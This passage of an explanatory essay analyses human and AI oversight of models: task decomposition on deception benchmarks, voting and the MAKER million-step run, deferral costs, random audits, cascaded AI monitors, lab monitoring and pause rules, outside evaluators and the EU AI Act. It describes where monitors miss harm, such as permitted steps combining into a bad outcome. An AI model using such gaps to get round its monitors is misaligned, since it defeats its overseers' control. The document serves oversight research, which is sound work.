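Since these were yes-or-no questions, someone guessing would get all 17 wrong only about once in 131,000 attempts. The final answers therefore probably didn't address the question. If so, this failure would be easier to fix than poor judgement. On the other 105 items, splitting produced 36 right answers, compared with 34 for unaided people and 32 for the AI. These differences are far too small to establish a benefit, but they show that the overall loss came from the deception transcripts.

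### Keeping the question in view

Shi and colleagues changed the method to prevent this. Gemini 3 Flash first stated the overall objective and then explained why each subtask mattered. It answered each subtask several times and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. People could edit the confident answers and had to answer the rest themselves. The model could split unresolved subtasks again, and people reviewed the final answer.

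Accuracy on deception questions didn't collapse again. On SHADE-Arena, committees using subtasks were right 71.7% of the time, the same as Gemini alone. On Liar's Bench, another set of deception questions, they were right 48.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for unaided committees and 42.6% for Gemini alone. The new instructions may be the reason, although the model and the rest of the procedure had changed too.

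Across all 3,163 test items, committees with subtasks reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for committees without subtasks and 64.9% for Gemini. The lead over Gemini came entirely from CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultural knowledge, where committees were already four points ahead of Gemini without subtasks. On the other seven datasets combined, the published figures imply that committees with subtasks were about one point less accurate than Gemini.

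People also had the least to fill in on CulturalBench. Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no unanswered ones. The method was meant to give people the uncertain parts of a problem, but they mostly reviewed answers Gemini had already filled in.

Reviewing such a worksheet can lead to the same over-reliance as seeing a finished answer. Committee accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with subtasks on questions that Gemini got wrong, and rose by 11.5 points on questions it got right. Committees' accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%. This comparison was observational too.

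One of their examples shows how a list of subtasks can steer people. A user had complained that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and raters had to judge which of two replies the user preferred. All three unaided raters correctly chose the first. Gemini's worksheet had several questions, such as which reply showed more empathy and which was better overall, with the second reply already filled in as the answer to each. All three raters who saw the worksheet chose the second reply.

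Splitting a question into subtasks can also lead people to different wrong answers. In another question, raters had to identify a Danish film director born 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer, neither of whom was named. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the worksheet showed only its answers to the subtasks. Each of the three raters started from a different producer that Gemini had filled in, and each ended with a different wrong director. Like the eating-disorder case, both examples come from the items where assistance had the largest effects.

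### What voting can correct

A simpler way to spend more compute is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers and each sample has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority of five samples is then right about 68% of the time (34.6% for exactly three right, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for five). If each sample has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

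More samples strengthen both effects:

| Chance that each sample is right | One sample | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 60% | 63% | 58% |

The models in the second and fourth rows have the same average accuracy. Voting steadily improves the second row's model, but it improves the fourth row's model at first and then makes it worse. With enough samples, the fourth row's model would get one half of the questions right and the other half wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. A designer therefore can't determine from average accuracy whether to use voting or how many samples to take.

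On half of that model's questions, the error is systematic and recurs across samples, so more sampling does not remove it. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over several answers, but it still has to be the most common answer.

Systematic errors are common in oversight tasks. For example, many of Qwen's unanimous answers on SHADE-Arena were wrong, so voting could not have corrected them. People can share errors too. In five logic puzzles that Shi and colleagues used, two out of three raters agreed on the wrong answer that everything was unknown. A router that picked the side with more internal agreement chose the raters' answer over Sonnet's, which was correct but less consistent.

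### A million steps without an error

Voting is far more effective when a problem consists of tiny steps that the model nearly always gets right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that combines voting with decomposition.

They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments found that models asked to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed completely as the number grew. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 moves, and practically no chance of completing a million.

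MAKER uses a separate call to the model for each move. Each call includes only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the position it leads to. The system repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because such responses tend to contain more errors.

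The reliability of this voting rule is easy to derive if there are only two candidate answers. Let each vote be right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes, it must have *w* + *k* votes of its own. Any particular order of those votes has probability *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ. Now reverse every vote. This gives an order in which the wrong answer wins by *k*, and its probability is *p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first order is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. Every way for the right answer to win pairs up with one way for it to lose, so the same ratio holds overall:

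**chance that the right answer wins = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)**

With *p* at 99%, the odds of choosing the right answer are 99 to 1 for a lead of one vote, 99² to 1 for a lead of two, and so on:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong step | Average votes per step | Chance of finishing a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | practically zero |
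| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three to four takes a third more votes and makes errors about 99 times rarer. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can handle very long tasks.

The steps have to be small for this to work. If one call covers many moves, two responses rarely agree on all of them, and the system wastes most of its votes. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula for the computation required, a model that is 99% accurate per move would need about 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

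For the full puzzle, MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, with a required lead of three. The model's error rate on ordinary responses was around one in a thousand, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

### Why the result needs independent errors and known steps

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every step. Suppose a million-step task contains one step on which the model favours the wrong answer and is right only 40% of the time. With a required lead of four, the chance of getting that step right is 16%, so the chance of finishing the task falls from 99% to about 16%. A larger required lead would lower it further.

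Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. This suggests that shared errors are rare, but the test covered only 1% of the puzzle, and one wrong step can be enough to ruin the solution. In the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, though MAKER still got it right. That many rounds would be extremely unlikely if the model's error rate on that step were one in a thousand, so the position must have been unusually difficult for the model.

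Discarding suspicious responses seems to have helped mainly with such steps. Long responses were too rare for discarding them to affect average accuracy much. But when the system rejected badly formatted responses instead of trying to repair them, the first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps.

Meyerson and colleagues also divided the puzzle in advance. They made each step a single move and gave the model a strategy that works for any even number of disks, to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. They knew the right move at every step, so they could measure *p* before choosing the required lead. An ordinary program can solve the puzzle, which makes it a convenient test but not an example of a model exceeding human understanding.

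Few oversight questions come with such a list. To decide whether an agent behaved deceptively, someone first has to work out which smaller questions would settle it, and GPT-5-mini's decomposition failed at this step. Voting on the gardening subtasks would only have made the answers about weeds more reliable. An overseer could use MAKER's method to check every action in a long record against a fixed rule, such as a ban on outside payments, but this check would miss harm that arises only when several permitted actions combine.

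### Spending more where the model is unsure

MAKER's voting rule already takes more votes on harder steps. It stops if the first three responses agree and continues if they don't. When *p*, the chance that a response is correct, is 99%, requiring a three-vote lead takes about 3.1 votes on average and picks the wrong answer about once in 970,000 steps. A majority vote over a fixed five responses is wrong about once in 100,000 steps. In the full run, the first three rounds accounted for nearly all the cost, so the extra votes on difficult steps added little.

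On harder questions, the same rule can spend its budget badly. For a required lead of three:

| Chance that each sample is right | Average votes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 98% |
| 60% | 8.1 | 77% |
| 40% | 8.1 | 23% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 2% |

Samples can disagree just as much when the model leans towards the wrong answer as when it leans towards the right one, so the rule allocates the same compute to the 60% and 40% rows. The extra votes help in the 60% row but make a wrong answer more likely in the 40% row. Allocating compute by disagreement also gives less of it to the strongest systematic errors, as in the last row, where the model is usually wrong but fairly consistent.

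The flagged cases in earlier studies had already received this kind of extra compute. Jain and colleagues' AI rater used a vote over as many as 50 runs per sentence, and GPT-5-mini used one over 20 answers per question, yet both were still often wrong on their low-confidence cases. More samples of the same kind would probably correct few of these errors, because the most common answer has usually stopped changing by 20 or 50 samples.

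The trained judge that Shi and colleagues tested predicted Qwen's errors about as well as agreement among five samples, with a fifth of the compute. A system could run this judge once on every question and use the saved compute for a different kind of work, such as a web search, on the questions it flags. Shi and colleagues didn't test this approach. The judge also became much less accurate when they removed Qwen's written reasoning from its input, so the reasoning can help locate errors even when it fails to prevent them.

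Another way to use more compute is to let a model reason for longer, but long reasoning can be a sign of trouble. In the Towers of Hanoi run, roughly 10% of responses longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues had seen the model become confused early and then analyse the position in circles. They cut responses off at 750 tokens and asked again. Confusion could have caused both the length and the errors, but the result suggests that on simple steps, a fresh attempt is a better use of compute than letting a confused one continue.

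A more accurate model can also cost more overall. Among the commercial models tested, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole puzzle because extra votes could make up for its errors cheaply. Voting works this way only when errors are mostly independent, so it would not help with a question that GPT-4.1 mini consistently misunderstands.

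Repeated sampling helps much more when a reliable verifier is available, because the right answer then has to appear only once rather than be the most common, as voting requires. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one of 22 attempts will be right 90% of the time, and at least one of 44 will be right 99% of the time. Using a lot of compute therefore suits problems such as formal proofs, where a machine can reject the failed attempts with little computation.

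When a check is imperfect, extra attempts can give a false impression of progress. If a model is right 10% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will pass the check from the previous section. But the first answer to pass has only a 35% chance of being right, however many attempts the overseer allows.

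## How human attention should be divided when models are more accurate

The three views each imply a different response to a flagged case, so a designer can treat the dispute as a choice among actions. The system can accept the model's answer, ask a person, run a check, use more test-time compute, or decline to act. If the designer can assign a loss to each outcome, the best action is the one with the smallest expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause, plus the loss from the action itself.

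### Choosing an action for a flagged case

In this invented example, each error counts as a loss of 100. On flagged cases, the model is as accurate as the better model in the first section's 1,000-case example, and the person is as accurate as the people in that example.

| Action | Accuracy afterwards | Cost of the action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's answer | 70% | 0 | 30 |
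| Ask a person | 54% | 5 | 51 |
| Run a check | 88% | 4 | 16 |
| Take more samples | 80% | 1 | 21 |

The 88% covers all flagged cases, including those that fail the check, so it assumes that the model tries again when an answer fails.

The check is the best of these actions, but the ranking depends on the cost of an error. If that cost is below 10, the system should accept the answer. Between 10 and 37.5, more sampling is best, and above 37.5 the check is best. Asking the person is never best with these figures, because they are less accurate than the model and cost more.

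Different accuracies can also reverse the order. If the model's errors are systematic, more sampling may leave its accuracy at 70%. The loss is then 31, which is worse than accepting the first answer. If the check raises accuracy only to 82%, its loss is 22, and sampling does better. The person would have to be right more than 75% of the time to beat accepting the answer, and more than 89% to beat the check.

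Jain and colleagues found that human raters were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the sentences it flagged. With that gap, if each error costs $100, asking a rater about a flagged sentence is better than accepting the AI's verdict as long as the consultation costs less than $10.80.

It can also be worth asking a person for information rather than a decision. Suppose the person in the table knows a fact that would raise the model's accuracy to 95%. The loss from asking for it would be 10 (5 for the remaining errors and 5 for the person's time), which is less than for any action in the table. The table also assumes that the system is allowed to act, which doesn't depend on its accuracy.

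### When to decline

Declining has a cost too, such as a delay or a missed benefit. In the example, it beats all four actions if it costs less than 16. But a system can also run the check first and decline only when the answer fails. Suppose the check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, as in the earlier section on checking. Out of 1,000 flagged cases, 725 pass, including 60 wrong answers, and 275 fail. The loss per case is then 10 (6 for the errors that pass and 4 for the check) plus 0.275 times the cost of declining. This gives three ranges:

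| Cost of declining | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 14 | Decline every flagged case |
| About 14 to 22 | Run the check and decline the failures |
| Above about 22 | Run the check and let the model retry the failures |

Declining becomes more attractive when some errors are much worse than others, so a designer should set the confidence threshold according to the stakes. Suppose that carrying out a dangerous plan causes a loss of 1,000 and blocking a safe one causes a loss of 10. If a model is 98% sure that a plan is safe, going ahead has an expected loss of 20 and blocking it has an expected loss of 9.8. The system should therefore block the plan, even though the plan would pass a 95% confidence threshold.

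Doing nothing isn't always safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, gives the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall. Blocking the AI's next action would leave the car moving, so the designer also needs a safe action to replace the blocked one.

Abstaining on low confidence also works only while the confidence score identifies the cases the system is likely to get wrong. Doku tested this on film ratings, using the number of past observations as the measure of confidence. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training data, raising the threshold reduced accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. A system may have plenty of data about tastes that have since changed. Measures based on how recent the data was, or on disagreement among several models, did better but didn't remove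 the problem.

### Auditing the cases nobody flagged

A reviewer who checks only flagged cases never sees the model's confident errors, which made up about three quarters of GPT-5-mini's errors in the routing study by Xu and colleagues. To find out how common confident errors are, the reviewer also has to check a random sample of unflagged cases.

Suppose the model is wrong on a share *e* of those cases. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is 4.9%. So if an auditor finds no errors in 300 randomly sampled cases, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

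A model with a low overall error rate can still be wrong often on a small group of cases. If it is wrong on 20% of a group that makes up 2% of its cases, a random sample of 300 cases will miss all of those errors about 30% of the time. A sample of this size is also unlikely to catch rare disasters, with only a 0.3% chance of including one of ten disastrous errors in a million cases. The auditor can do much better by sampling high-stakes cases more heavily. If all ten errors were among 3,000 large payments, a random sample of 300 of those payments would include at least one error about 65% of the time.

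This arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 2%, not 1%, and if they notice none, they will pass any system. The non-specialists in Recchia and colleagues' experiment would have done worse than the auditor who notices half, since under the assumption made earlier they rejected only about 26% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A clean audit by such people would put the error rate below about 4%, but they would rarely produce one, because they would also reject about 30 right answers in every 300.

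One way to measure an auditor's ability is to plant known errors. Shah and colleagues recommend this for AI monitors, using slightly altered real examples so that the monitor can't tell which ones are tests. It should work for people too. An auditor who catches all 20 planted errors probably notices more than 86% of errors of that kind (again at 95% confidence). But people can plant only errors they understand, so the test can't show how many subtler ones the auditor would miss.

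### Where human work moves

Improving a check can prevent more errors than answering flagged cases one at a time, because the improvement affects every answer that goes through the check. Suppose 10,000 flagged cases a month go through the check described above, and the model is wrong on 3,000 of them. The check passes 600 of these wrong answers. If people find and fix a flaw that accounts for half of those 600, they prevent 300 errors a month. At the rate in Jain and colleagues' experiment, gaining 300 correct verdicts through deferral would take about 2,800 flagged sentences, each with five or six human ratings. The comparison assumes that people can find the flaw, which may be difficult, but they only have to find it once.

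As models improve, human work should therefore move towards tasks that don't require people to beat the model at its own task:

| Work | What people need to do well |
|---|---|
| Writing specifications | State what counts as success and what counts as harm |
| Testing verifiers | Construct wrong answers that might pass |
| Auditing random samples | Recognise errors, with plenty of time for each case |
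| Deciding aims and permissions | Know what they want and what they have the right to allow |
| Answering flagged cases | Be more accurate than the model on those cases |

Specifications and permissions overlap. Shah and colleagues suggest training a system to check with the user before taking important and irreversible actions, and to pause if the user reacts unexpectedly badly. Somebody still has to decide which actions count as important. A model could suggest a list, but the people affected by those actions should approve it.

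It is hard to say in general how many hours each kind of work should get. Audits are the easiest to plan because the arithmetic gives a minimum of about 300 cases for each type of decision where a 1% limit would be useful. People should keep answering flagged cases only where measurements show that their answers improve the result.

### What laboratories proposed in 2025 and reported in 2026

Google DeepMind's plan already gives much of this work to AI. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI from exceeding human ability, and they expect that careful human oversight of every action would cost too much. A cheap AI monitor therefore checks everything first and passes unclear or suspicious cases to more capable and expensive monitors. Uncertain cases thus get further AI review before they take up anyone's time, much as the second view recommends. The most expensive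 level can still include people, for example as judges of a debate between two models.

Using two monitors in sequence can save human attention. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful. A cheap monitor flags 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,100 actions in total. A better monitor checks these and flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. People then review about 194 actions, nearly half of them harmful. However, the monitors miss about six harmful actions, so people would still need to audit some of the actions the monitors cleared.

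Shah and colleagues think even a high-confidence alarm should usually lead to a detailed audit rather than a shutdown, because shutting the system down has such large downsides. They also discuss having the system generate the action several times and carry out the least suspicious version. If every version looks suspicious, there is more reason to audit.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in operation. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly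 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference.

Under ordinary deferral, a person's answer replaces the model's even if the person is guessing. Under the 30-minute rule, people who can't tell what is happening stop the activity, so they don't need to be more accurate than the model in general, as long as they don't dismiss a real alarm. The rule works better for a training run, which can usually be paused safely, than it would for the car heading for a wall.

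OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder rule for an internal model that works for long periods. A monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. The user knows what they asked for, but may dismiss a valid alert because they want the task finished.

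People review very little of what such monitors examine. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, raised moderate alerts for people to review, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. A random audit of sessions without alerts would be a better test of what the monitor misses.

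In September, OpenAI said it had introduced clearer rules for escalating concerns and that its Astra model must pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that he wants shared safety requirements backed by outside auditors, governments or international organisations.

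### Outside evaluators

Most of what the public knows about these safeguards comes from the companies that run them. Shah and colleagues suggest that outside partners could test safeguards against misuse, partly to avoid shared blind spots, but their plan mostly leaves out governance. In late 2026, laboratories began to give outsiders a larger role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is starting to get employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

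This access lets evaluators examine the oversight system as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier, during training or internal use. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover everything it runs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Random audits and planted errors would suit this well, for example in testing a claim that a monitor catches 95% of attempts to bypass a restriction.

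The arrangements are voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies still have considerable control over what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. This control matters because the audit arithmetic works only if the auditor chooses the sample. If the company chooses the 300 cases, a clean result may reflect only how it selected them.

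### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, including some used in biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

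- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

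The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 requires these people to be more accurate than the system. An overseer could notice a failed camera, or stop a system that is behaving strangely, without matching the system's usual performance. So a less accurate overseer can probably meet the requirement if they are competent at overseeing. But Article 14 also says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, which a reviewer who approves everything, or whose overrides mostly add errors, would be unlikely to do.

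A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches and 990 are right. Two people check each match, and each independently confirms 90% of right matches and 20% of wrong ones:

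| | Right matches | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 990 | 10 |
| After two confirmations | about 802 | 0.4 |

Each person judges only about 90% of the matches correctly, compared with 99% for the system, yet together they remove nearly all the wrong ones. They can do this because they can only block a match, not replace it with another. They also block 188 correct matches, so the rule is worthwhile if a wrong match is at least 20 times as bad as a missed one. If the same lookalikes fool both people, the number of wrong matches falls only to two.

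The duty concerning automation bias may be the hardest to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Recchia and colleagues' warning to participants didn't prevent over-reliance.

### Accountability and its price

Some people would have humans make certain decisions even if this caused more errors. An official who refuses someone bail can explain the decision, answer questions about it and lose their job for abusing their power. A model can produce an explanation, but nobody can hold it responsible in the same way. If no person is responsible for a decision, someone harmed by it may have nobody to challenge.

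In the first section's example, sending flagged cases to people led to 8 fewer right answers per thousand. That loss might be acceptable for decisions about someone's liberty, but it is harder to defend for medical scans, since most patients would presumably prefer the right diagnosis.

But this argument works only if the responsible person has real control. A reviewer who can't judge the model's answers, and signs off on hundreds of them a day, takes the blame for errors they couldn't have prevented. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people stop worrying about an AI system once a human is overseeing it.

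Responsibility could instead rest with whoever decides to use the system, sets its thresholds and can switch it off. A hospital director, for example, could answer for a diagnostic system's error rate without reading any scans. This would keep a person in charge with little loss of accuracy, although a misdiagnosed patient might not be satisfied with an explanation of the error rate.

A right of appeal to a person would help with individual cases. It brings in people who may know facts the system lacked, and it can reveal errors that the model made with high confidence. But someone who wrongly receives a loan has little reason to complain, so finding errors in people's favour would still take a random audit.
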